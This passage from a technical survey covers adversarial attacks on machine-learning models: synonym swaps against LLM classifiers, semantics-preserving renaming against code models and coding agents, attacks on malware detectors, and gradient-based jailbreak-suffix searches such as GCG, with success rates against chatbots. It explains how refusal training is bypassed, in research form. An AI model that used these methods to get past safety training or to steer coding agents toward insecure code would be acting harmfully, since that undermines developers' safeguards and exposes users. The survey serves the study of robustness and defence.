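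This method was tested on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, and compared with SSPAttack, an earlier method that uses only the predicted label. The altered text had to pass a similarity threshold like TextFooler's.

| Task | Llama, SSPAttack | Llama, with confidence | Mistral, SSPAttack | Mistral, with confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentences | 9.7% | 19.7% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
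| News topics | 26.7% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Yes-or-no questions that need reasoning | 29.7% | 45.7% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

Successful attacks that used confidence ratings took 11 to 43 queries on average, compared with 20 to 159 for SSPAttack. Success rates were highest on the questions, where both models were right only about 60% of the time before the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so many of those correct answers were probably easy to change. The similarity filter was again lenient. In one example from Formento and colleagues, it allowed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to become "a blithely serious heed at young women", which changed the label to negative.

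Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attacked with nothing but the label. Their method starts from the far side of the decision boundary, like the label-only attacks on images:

1. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can.
2. It proposes a new synonym at one of the positions that still differ.
3. It rates the proposal before sending it to the model. The rating rises with the text's quality and with how often changes at that position have gone along with a wrong label.
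4. It usually sends proposals that rate well and sometimes a poorer one, so that the search doesn't get stuck, and again restores original words where the label stays wrong.

With 50 queries for a short film review and 200 for a Yelp review, the results were:

| Model | Short film reviews: success, words changed | Yelp reviews: success, words changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 90.7%, 14.0% | 97.1%, 8.2% |
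| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 89.6%, 14.9% | 63.1%, 12.9% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 96.6%, 11.4% | 74.7%, 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7%, 19.8% | 50.7%, 22.3% |

The version name listed for GPT-4o belongs to a "mini" variant, so the last row may describe a smaller model. The two 7B models were no harder to fool than BERT on short reviews, but all three language models were harder to fool on long ones. The new search left fewer words changed than the rival label-only attacks in the test, but it did not raise the success rate, because they all begin with the same random replacement and therefore succeed on the same texts. On short reviews with GPT-4o, the best rival attack left 31.8% of the words changed.

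Word swaps on short film reviews succeeded 71.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 19.7% of the time against Llama-3. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the limits on the attack. Formento and colleagues, who tested Llama-3, allowed five swaps and required a similarity equivalent to a cosine of about 0.88. Guo and colleagues set no minimum similarity, and their altered reviews for GPT-4o averaged 0.79, so a typical one would have failed Formento and colleagues' requirement.

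Guo and colleagues also had ten volunteers label altered reviews, but only those made to attack BERT. The volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of the long IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of the short ones. The attack changed about 4% of the words in a long review, and readers could still tell the reviewer's opinion from the rest. A 20-word review gives readers far fewer words to judge from. Up to three in ten of the reported successes on short reviews may therefore be texts whose sentiment had become unclear or reversed.

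Transfer attacks used to work poorly on text. When TextFooler altered IMDB reviews to fool one model, other models still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes a stronger transfer attack, which succeeded 97.9% of the time on IMDB against a BERT classifier protected by the SHIELD defence. The method has also been used to attack Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, using several surrogates at once.

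Language models can also write the altered texts. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B served both as attackers and as classifiers of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. A language model isn't limited to a list of synonyms, but it seems to need feedback from its target. When Formento and colleagues had the model swap words to fool itself without this feedback, the attack succeeded less than 4% of the time.

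## Models that read program code

Developers use models that read source code to find bugs, detect copied functions, suggest names and repair programs. Like text, code is a discrete input, but running it shows what it does. People have to judge whether a review keeps its meaning after an attacker swaps a word, while "unchanged meaning" has an exact definition for a program. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines two programs as observationally equivalent if they behave alike on every possible input, meaning that they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same outside effects, and stop in the same cases.

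Many edits to a program don't change what it does. A programmer can rename a local variable, add code that never runs, swap the two branches of an "if" statement and negate its condition, or rewrite one kind of loop as another.

The definition is exact but can be hard to check. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, as Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) note in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Researchers therefore rely on tests and on rules for edits that should preserve a program's behavior. Even simple rules have exceptions. Changing a + b to b + a is safe for numbers but not for text, where "ab" becomes "ba". Some Python programs look up their own variables by name, so renaming variables can break them. If a rule fails at one place in 10,000 and an attacker applies it at 5,000 places, the chance of at least one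 failure is 39%.

Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 edits at every suitable place in three large projects, and all of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same result as before. This is strong evidence that the edits don't change what the programs do, though tests cover only part of a program's behavior.

### A renaming that changes the label

This short C function checks whether a buffer is empty:

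```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

Renaming the variable changes two words:

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

The two versions do exactly the same thing. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and its descriptions, to predict whether a function contains a security vulnerability. The fine-tuned model classified the first version correctly and the second wrongly.

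Whether a function is vulnerable depends on what it does, so an edit that preserves its behavior can't change the correct label. The dispute over which altered reviews should count as successes therefore doesn't arise here, though it can in other tasks. For example, a model that identifies a program's author may reasonably use the author's habits in naming variables, and renaming them removes real evidence.

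### Choosing a name by gradient

Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, used the gradient to find a new name. Their attack, DAMP, represents a variable's name as a list with one entry for every name in the model's vocabulary. The entry for the current name is 1 and all others are 0. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how much each possible name would raise the loss:

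∂L/∂vᵢ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) · eᵢ

Here vᵢ is the entry for name i, eᵢ is that name's embedding, and g₁ to gₖ are the gradients at the k places where the variable appears. HotFlip's estimate ranks the names in the same order, because it differs only in subtracting the old name's value from each entry. DAMP renames the variable, runs the model to check the result, and repeats if necessary.

Renaming a variable changes the input everywhere the variable appears, which gives the attacker an advantage over swapping a single word in a text. In one sorting function, the variable "array" appears nine times. After the DAMP attack renamed it "ttypes", code2vec, a model that suggests names for Java methods, changed its suggestion from "sort" to "contains" with 99.97% confidence. Adding an unused variable called "upperhexdigits" to the original function changed the suggestion to "escape".

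Yefet and colleagues also attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which fill a blank in C# code with one of a few candidate variables. In these attacks, DAMP could rename only a variable that was neither the right answer nor the target. The table gives success rates on code that each model handled correctly before the attack. Random search had the same number of tries as DAMP.

| Model and edit | Any wrong answer, random search | Any wrong answer, DAMP | Chosen answer, DAMP |
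| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| code2vec, one variable renamed | 65.9% | 94.0% | 38.5% (average of ten targets) |
| code2vec, one unused variable added | 45.1% | 78.2% | 17.2% (average of ten targets) |
| GGNN, one variable renamed | 3.8% | 42.0% | 31.0% |
| GNN-FiLM, one variable renamed | 4.4% | 16.5% | 12.4% |

The paper's headline figure for targeted attacks, 89%, belongs to the easiest of the ten target names, "mergeFrom". For "clear", the rate was 17%.

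Code2vec depends so heavily on variable names that random ones fooled it two times in three. For four of the ten targets, picking the variable name most closely associated with the target in the training data, which requires no gradient, worked better than DAMP's renaming. The graph networks were harder to fool, partly because they chose among at most a handful of variables, while code2vec chose among about 200,000 method names. Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their adversarial examples transferred between models.

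### Names that a programmer would accept

A computer ignores the choice of a local variable's name, but a colleague reviewing the code may reject a strange one. An earlier attack, MHM, had renamed "buffer" in the function above to "qmp_async_cmd_handler". Yang and colleagues designed ALERT to find names that fit the code around them:

1. It hides the pieces of each variable name, asks a code model to fill them in, and keeps the 30 candidates whose embeddings are closest to the original's.
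2. It ranks the variables by importance, as BERT-Attack ranks words, but adds up all the places where each variable appears.
3. It replaces names greedily in that order, and runs a genetic search if this fails.

Four programmers rated the new names in 100 functions on how natural they were and how well they preserved meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, ALERT's names averaged about 4 and MHM's about 2. The next table gives ALERT's success rates, again counting only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. GraphCodeBERT resembles CodeBERT, but its input also includes a map of how values pass between variables.

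| Task | CodeBERT: accuracy before attack | CodeBERT: attack success | GraphCodeBERT: accuracy before attack | GraphCodeBERT: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding vulnerable functions | 63.8% | 53.6% | 63.7% | 77.0% |
| Deciding whether two functions do the same thing | 97.0% | 27.8% | 97.4% | 8.0% |
| Identifying the author | 90.4% | 35.8% | 89.5% | 61.5% |

The high success rates for vulnerable functions partly reflect weak models, which were right less than two-thirds of the time before the attack. The two models had nearly equal accuracy on every task but very different success rates, so accuracy doesn't explain the rest of the pattern. The map of values doesn't explain it either, since renaming leaves the map intact and GraphCodeBERT was still easier to fool on two of the three tasks.

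### Newer models and coding agents

Larger models are not reliably harder to fool. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 rewrote programs to mislead models that identify a program's author. It fooled CodeBERT 17.8% of the time, the larger DeepSeek-Coder 28.7% and Code Llama 56.6%. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) likewise reports no connection between size and robustness in models that repair bugs. Renaming local variables reduced the models' rate of finding a correct repair within ten attempts by 50.5% to 57.3%. Renaming a function's parameters had much less effect, although the new names came from the same kind of search for natural substitutes.

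In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict the output of short Python functions. They replaced all the variable names with random ones from popular Python projects, and separately made structural edits such as swapping branches and adding dead code.

| Model | Original code | Renamed variables | Structural edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
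| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 99.1% to 76.2%, when Spiess and colleagues left the programs alone and added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt. Its near-perfect score may therefore have depended on the exact wording of a well-known benchmark, so that any change would lower it, rather than renaming in particular. Gemini 3 Pro's score hardly changed in either test.

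Mahmud and colleagues tested coding agents, which read whole projects, run tests and edit files. They gave 54 real software issues from two benchmarks to two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode, each combined with four models. Each combination attempted every issue 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 randomly rewritten versions. The share of issues solved was lower on the rewritten versions in 13 of the 16 comparisons, one for each combination and benchmark, and six of these falls were statistically significant. The largest fall, 6.7 percentage points, was for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on one benchmark, and three issues caused about two-thirds of it. With OpenCode on the same benchmark, Opus was the least affected of the four models.

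Some agents could undo the edits. One checked the project's history, found that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and restored the earlier version. Another searched for a term from the issue and was misled by unused text that contained the same term. The edits also raised the cost of running agents by up to 23%.

These rewrites were random, so 6.7 points is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve with the same edits. *NameTrap* (2026) reports higher rates for variable names chosen to steer agents towards insecure code. The attack's average success rate across the models tested was 29.8% with OpenCode, 21.9% with Claude Code and 15.3% with Codex. The rate depended as much on the agent program as on the model. For Gemma 4 31B, it was 75.0% in OpenCode, 30.0% in Claude Code and 11.8% in Codex. A defence added to the prompt brought the rate for GPT-5.4-mini to zero in one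 agent, but Qwen 3.5 in Claude Code still followed the misleading names 37.5% of the time.

### Feature space and problem space

Unlike the models above, which read source code directly, many malware detectors reduce a program to a list of features, such as whether it uses a particular system function. An attacker can calculate which change to the list would fool the model, but there may be no working program that has the resulting features. For example, the changed list might record that a program calls its own functions three times but contains no functions.

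Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs. If x is the original list and δ the change that the attacker wants, the altered program usually has the features

x + δ + η

The term η represents side effects, the other features that change because the program still has to work. Suppose a classifier attributes a program to Alice when its score is above zero, and the program scores 1.0. If only the function count changed, adding one function would lower the score by 1.5, to −0.5, and the attack would succeed. In a real program, the function also needs a call and a variable. If these raise the score by 0.8, the final score is 0.3 and the classifier still attributes the program to Alice.

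The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that the step from program to list generally can't be reversed or differentiated, so attacks on the programs themselves are almost always black-box. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) says that researchers who start from the list use an approximate reverse step.

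Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working program can fool the model only if some allowed change to the feature list also fools it. If the searches are perfect, attacks on programs therefore can't succeed more often than attacks on feature lists. The two success rates are equal if the attacker can produce every allowed feature change exactly, which is nearly true of image files because an attacker can set each pixel separately. For programs, the success rate can be much lower, and *Phantomware* (2026) notes that some malware may have no working variant that fools a given detector.

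In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues attacked malware classifiers by adding features to the lists that describe Android apps. They added at most 20 of 545,333 possible features to each list, and used only kinds that would not interfere with how the app works. Depending on the network and its training data, the attack made the classifier mislabel 35% to 84% of the malware it had previously detected. They compare this with a success rate of up to 97% for a similar attack on images of digits.

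These rates may still overstate how often attacks would evade a complete detection system. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a detector could remove such additions, which the app never uses, before classifying it. Besides the usual requirements that attackers make only permitted edits and preserve the program's function, they therefore require that the altered program survive this kind of cleaning and look plausible to a person. They designed their own attack to meet all four requirements. On data from about 170,000 Android apps, it produced working apps that evaded a leading detector and a hardened version of it, typically within minutes. Attacks are thus harder when they must produce a working program instead of just an altered list of features, but they are still possible.

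A strict rule that attacks must preserve a program's meaning lowers their success rate only if it protects the features that the model relies on. Code2vec relies on names, which attackers can change freely under this rule, and one renaming fooled it 94% of the time. Grosse and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a detector only on features from the part of the app that their attack could change. The attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%.

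### Defences against exact edits

A defender who knows exactly which edits are permitted can also remove whatever those edits can change. Yefet and colleagues replaced every variable name with the same placeholder during both training and use, so renaming variables could not affect the model. They compared this with two defences that keep most names, adversarial training and outlier detection. Outlier detection hides a name whose embedding is far from those of the other names in the code. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are for methods whose names the original code2vec had predicted correctly.

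| Defence | F1 without attack | Success, variable renamed | Success, unused variable added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 94% | 78% |
| Outlier detection | 97.9 | 26% | 3% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31% | 1% |
| No variable names | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row hold for any attack that changes only variable names, however good its search. Text classifiers have no equivalent defense, because synonyms are rarely exact and merging them loses meaning. The defense lowers F1 by about ten points, since names contain useful information. Outlier detection lowers it much less, but Yefet and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could search among less unusual names, and ALERT already gives priority to names with embeddings close to the original's.

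Evidence that adversarial training protects code models is often weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on ALERT's examples, and it then correctly classified 87.6% of the examples that had previously fooled it. They did not attack the fine-tuned model again, so the figure doesn't show how often a new search for adversarial examples would succeed. Training against one attack also protects only partly against another. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026), vulnerability detectors tested with the attack Strike averaged 68.6% accuracy when trained on Strike's examples and 55.4% when trained on examples from another attack, CODA.

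*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) proposes pretraining a model to give equivalent versions of a program similar embeddings. The versions can differ in their loops and branches as well as their names. This training encourages the model to treat them alike but doesn't guarantee it, whereas replacing names with placeholders guarantees it for versions that differ only in names.

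Such a guarantee covers only the edits that the defender has removed. For example, deleting all unused code before classification would stop many attacks that add it, but no program can recognise all the code that will never run. Whether two programs are equivalent is also undecidable, so a defender can't reduce all equivalent programs to one standard form, and an attacker can use an edit that the defence doesn't cover.

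## Language models attacked with optimised token sequences

Attacking a chatbot by adding tokens to a request is difficult because the attacker has to search for tokens that work. The attacker often doesn't have to preserve meaning, as someone altering a review would, or function, as someone altering a program would.

### Forcing a fixed output

Token forcing means finding a short token sequence that makes a language model output a fixed string. Suppose a user asks a model to name a city in Spain and adds a 20-token suffix chosen to produce the reply "blue paper lantern". The probability of each token in the reply depends on everything before it. If the target string consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and t₃, the attacker looks for the suffix s that minimises

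loss(s) = −log p(t₁ | x, s) − log p(t₂ | x, s, t₁) − log p(t₃ | x, s, t₁, t₂)

where x is the request. With a random suffix the three probabilities might be 0.0001, 0.02 and 0.5. Their product is one in a million, and the loss is 13.8. A better suffix might raise them to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.51.

Many chatbots can run in a mode that always writes the most likely token. In that mode, a loss below 0.69 guarantees that the model writes the exact target string, because the product of the token probabilities is then above one half, so each probability must be too. Above 0.69, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the model writes the string. A 16-token string in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 1.7, and the model still writes it exactly. The loss is also 1.7 if 15 tokens are certain and one has a probability of 0.18, but another token may well be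 more likely in that position, and the model would write that one instead. Researchers therefore use the loss to guide the search and then run the model to check whether the attack worked.

Asking the model to repeat a harmless string like this one would usually work as well. Optimised sequences matter when a model has learned to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two such tasks. The first required the model to output a particular harmful string, on average 16 tokens long, and the second required it to comply with a harmful request in any words. Because a request can be answered in many ways, the researchers forced only the opening of the reply, in which the model agrees and restates the request. A model that began this way usually went on to answer. Forcing just the first word was riskier, because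 the search could end on a suffix that replaced the request with a harmless one, such as asking for a joke.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The attack that Zou and his co-authors introduced, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts from an arbitrary suffix and repeats five steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if any token in the vocabulary replaced any token in the suffix.
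2. Shortlist the tokens with the best estimates at each position.
3. Draw a batch of single swaps at random from all the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each altered text and compute its actual loss.
5. Keep the text with the lowest loss.

The first step uses the same estimate as HotFlip, the attack on text classifiers described earlier. Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix tokens and shortlisted 256 candidates for each, which gives 5,120 possible swaps per iteration. They tested 512 of these at each of 500 iterations, so a full search took 256,000 forward passes and covered a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

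The forward passes in the fourth step take nearly all of the computation. GCG needs them because its estimate, like HotFlip's, can be badly wrong when the new token's embedding is far from the old one.

GCG grew out of AutoPrompt, a method for finding out what language models learn before fine-tuning (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020). AutoPrompt searches for a few tokens that, when added to a film review, lead a model to fill a blank with a word that reveals the review's sentiment. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly with AutoPrompt's tokens and 85.2% with a handwritten prompt, although AutoPrompt's tokens read like a random list of words. Like GCG, AutoPrompt uses the gradient to shortlist candidates and then checks them with forward passes.

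At each step, AutoPrompt chooses one position and tests candidate tokens only there, while GCG tests candidates at all positions. Suppose that only 2 of the 20 positions allow an improvement, and that 5% of the shortlisted tokens at those positions would lower the loss. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it can lower the loss in only 10% of steps. About 51 of GCG's 512 tests fall on the two useful positions, which gives it a 93% chance of finding at least one token that lowers the loss.

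### Relaxing the choice of tokens

Another approach is to make the input continuous, follow the gradient in small steps as in an image attack, and convert the result back into tokens. These methods differ mainly in when they convert back.

GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack, searches for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. It comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). Each position has a score θᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, so a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens need 640,000 scores. To compute a gradient, the attack adds a random number gᵢ to each score and turns the results into the weights of a blend:

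wᵢ = exp((θᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T)

A lower temperature T concentrates the blend on fewer tokens. Without the random numbers, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at T = 10, while at T = 0.1 the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight. The attack adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over many draws. It can also penalise text that is unlikely or that strays from an original sentence (*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). Finally, it draws real token sequences from the distribution.

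A low temperature makes each draw close to a real token, but the scores can still spread the probability over several tokens. With the scores above, the first token is drawn 67% of the time. If the most likely token at each of the 20 positions has that same probability, the sequence made of those tokens is drawn about 0.03% of the time. The attack may therefore have lowered the average loss without finding any single sequence that works.

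PEZ, from Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, converts to real tokens at every step. It keeps a continuous suffix ξ and updates it by

ξₙₑₓₜ = ξ − α∇L(Proj(ξ))

where Proj replaces each embedding with that of the nearest token. The model only ever sees real tokens, but the step changes the continuous copy. Imagine two tokens at 0 and 1 on a line, with the copy at 0.1 and each step moving it by 0.1. For the first few steps the nearest token stays at 0, so the gradient stays the same and the copy keeps moving. Once it passes 0.5, the token changes. If the new token turns out to be worse, the gradient there may push the copy back, and the search can go back and forth between the two. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) used 3,000 such steps to find a text prompt that matches a given picture.

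Zou and colleagues compared all four methods on two open chat models, with 100 strings and 100 requests. The table gives each method's success rate (%) when it built a separate suffix for each string or request.

| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Llama-2-7B, exact string | Vicuna-7B, request | Llama-2-7B, request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
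| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 |

Testing whether an attack can make a model output an exact string distinguishes the methods much better than testing whether it can make the model comply with a request. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt and GCG do almost equally well at getting the model to comply, but GCG produced 88 of the 100 exact strings and AutoPrompt produced 25. Exact strings can also be scored without a judge, while for the requests someone had to decide whether a reply was a reasonable attempt to comply.

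A year later, relaxation did much better. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, gave each position a list of token weights that are never negative and add up to 1. After each gradient step, two projections restore the rules:

- The simplex projection subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the rest add up to 1. Weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Many tokens drop out entirely in this way.
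- The entropy projection limits how evenly the weight can spread, measured by 1 − Σwᵢ². This is 0 for a single token, 0.375 for the weights above and close to 1 for an even blend of many tokens.

The attack then takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting discrete text, and keeps the best text found so far. In one example, the projections reduced the number of candidate tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about ten.

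After 60 seconds on Vicuna, this attack had succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because it worked on 25 requests in parallel and Geisler and colleagues divided the time among them. GBDA's 40% is ten times the rate that Zou and colleagues found. Geisler and colleagues had tried 128 configurations of GBDA before the comparison, so the earlier result may have been due as much to tuning as to relaxation.

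Their way of counting successes probably raised all three rates, since they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this method with having GPT-4o judge whether the replies were harmful. On a small Qwen model, GCG's success rate was 93.3% when measured by refusal phrases and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o.

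### Do the sequences work on other models?

GCG needs the model's weights, so an attack on a commercial chatbot has to transfer from an open model. To make transfer more likely, Zou and colleagues searched for universal suffixes by summing the losses over 25 requests and several open models. They added each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. Attacks on image classifiers use ensembles of surrogate models for the same purpose.

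A universal suffix built on Llama-2-7B succeeded against that model on 84% of 100 requests that the search had not used, compared with 56% for suffixes built separately for each request. Perhaps a search over many requests is less likely to get stuck on the peculiarities of one.

Between models the results varied widely. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together and 2.1% for Claude. Its detailed results, for 388 requests, are more informative:

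| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix built on four open models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The 2.1% success rate is for Claude 2 only, and nearly half of the requests succeeded against Claude 1. The highest rates count a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked. For PaLM-2, each suffix was also tried eight times because the model's replies varied. If three of the suffixes had succeeded independently of one another on GPT-4, at least one would have worked on about 65% of requests. The actual figure was 46.9% even with a fourth suffix, so the suffixes mostly worked on the same requests.

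Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the surrogates, was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Success on other models rose during the first half of a search and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates kept falling slowly. Image attacks overfit a surrogate in the same way.

Later tests on open models give reason to doubt that such rates would hold today, though they measure direct attacks rather than transfer. Even with access to the weights, GCG got harmful replies from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on only 4.0% of requests in the test by Tan and colleagues. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.0% and 0% for Qwen3-4B on two sets of requests. A suffix built on another model would usually do worse than one built on the target.

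Short searches can also produce low success rates. Tan and colleagues tested 100 swaps per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 forward passes, less than a tenth of the number used in 2023. Their results show that a brief GCG search rarely succeeds on this model, but a longer or better one might succeed more often.

### Searching without a gradient

An attacker who can compute the loss but not its gradient can still run the forward passes in GCG's fourth step, and several methods use only forward passes.

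The simplest is random search, which Square Attack uses on images. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues built a text version that replaces up to four neighbouring tokens at a time, and fewer later in the search. Another method, QCG, changes one token at a time but keeps a pool of the 128 best suffixes, so a poor early choice does less harm.

BEAST builds the suffix from left to right, never changes an earlier token, and stops when the suffix reaches its full length. At each step, the version in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) proposes seven next tokens for each of seven partial suffixes and keeps the best seven of the 49 results. A language model proposes the tokens, so the suffix reads more like ordinary text. In the paper's tests, the attack got past a filter for improbable text.

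### Fourteen methods with equal compute

Researchers usually tested new search methods on different models, with different budgets and sometimes with different losses, so their reported success rates can't show which method is best. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) reimplemented 14 methods and tested them on the same four open models, which had between 8 and 26 billion parameters, using 15 harmful requests and three random starting points for each request. Every run used 20 suffix tokens, the same loss and at most about as much computation as one original GCG run.

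For each combination of model, request and starting point, they ranked the methods from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each reached. The table gives the average ranks of five of them.

| Method | Source of proposed swaps | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAL | gradient, with several changes to GCG | about 3 |
| MAC | gradient, averaged over earlier steps | about 3.5 |
| GCG | gradient | about 4.5 |
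| RAL | random numbers in place of the gradient | about 5 |
| HotFlip | gradient, with no check of the actual loss | last |

Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are more than 1.48 apart. By that test, PAL was better than GCG, HotFlip was worse than every other method, and GCG and RAL were not significantly different. MAC uses the same kind of momentum that helps image attacks transfer.

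GBDA and PEZ ranked low, which agrees with the 2023 results. The comparison did not include Geisler and colleagues' projected gradient descent, so it doesn't show that relaxation methods are generally a poor choice. BEAST and a similar method also ranked low, partly because they are designed to stop before using the full compute budget, in some cases after less than a tenth of it. They ranked higher when all methods had a smaller budget.

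A low loss is only useful to an attacker if the model complies. When Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods by how harmful the replies were, the order was nearly the same as the ranking by loss, with a correlation of 0.90. The order was also similar when they attacked models that produce text embeddings for search engines (0.94). But they ran most methods with the settings from the original papers, and tuning each one for the four models might have changed the order.

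*Claudini* (2026) also compares attacks under a fixed compute budget, where the goal is to make a model output random token sequences. It reports that search methods designed by an AI agent reached a loss ten times lower than the best of 25 tuned earlier methods.

### What the gradient contributes

The gradient probably helps. RAL is a variant of PAL that uses random numbers in place of the gradient, and PAL ranked about two places higher, a significant difference. RAL did about as well as GCG, but that comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect because RAL is not a variant of GCG.

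RAL also differs from GCG in more than its lack of a gradient. It tests 32 swaps per step where GCG tests 512, so it can take about 16 times as many steps with the same number of forward passes. Frequent small improvements may make up for worse proposals. PAL tests 128 swaps per step, so its comparison with RAL isn't fully controlled either. A direct test of the gradient's contribution would replace it with random numbers and leave the rest of GCG unchanged.

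HotFlip's last place is easier to interpret, because the version in this comparison follows the gradient's best estimate at each step without running the model to check it. Random proposals checked with a forward pass did far better than unchecked gradient proposals, so most of GCG's success must come from the forward passes.

The benefit of the shortlist depends on how rare good swaps are. If one random swap in 1,000 lowers the loss, a batch of 512 random swaps has a 40% chance of containing at least one improvement. If the gradient makes improvements ten times as common in the shortlist, a batch drawn from it has a 99% chance. But if one random swap in 100 lowers the loss, the random batch already has a 99% chance, and a better shortlist can only make the improvements larger. Good swaps should be common at the start of a search and rare near the end, so the gradient may be most useful late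 in a run.

GCG seems to need only an approximate gradient. Ciosek and colleagues replaced the backward pass with a linear function trained to predict the gradient from the model's activations during a forward pass. They left the rest of GCG unchanged, including the check of the actual loss.

| Model and set of requests | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
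| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the differences exceeds the uncertainty, which is up to ten percentage points on JailbreakBench. The version with predicted gradients produced attacks 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Its formula fits only the model and kind of request used to train it, so an attacker has to spend time training it first.

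Ciosek and colleagues also tried a single random suffix per request, with no search. It succeeded on 1.0% to 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.0% to 8.1% for Llama-2-7B. Almost half of the requests behind GCG's 17.2% success rate on Llama-2 may therefore be ones that the model would answer with many different suffixes. This baseline doesn't show how well random proposals would work inside GCG, because it never checks the loss or improves the suffix.

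### Are larger models harder to attack?

In these results, a model's training seems to affect how often GCG succeeds more than its size does. In the table above, GCG succeeded more often on Llama-2-7B, the largest model, than on Qwen3-4B. It also succeeded about ten times as often on Qwen2.5-3B as on the newer Qwen3-4B, although the two are close in size and come from the same company. In the results from Tan and colleagues, GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. But those three models come from different companies, which trained them differently, so size may not explain the drop.

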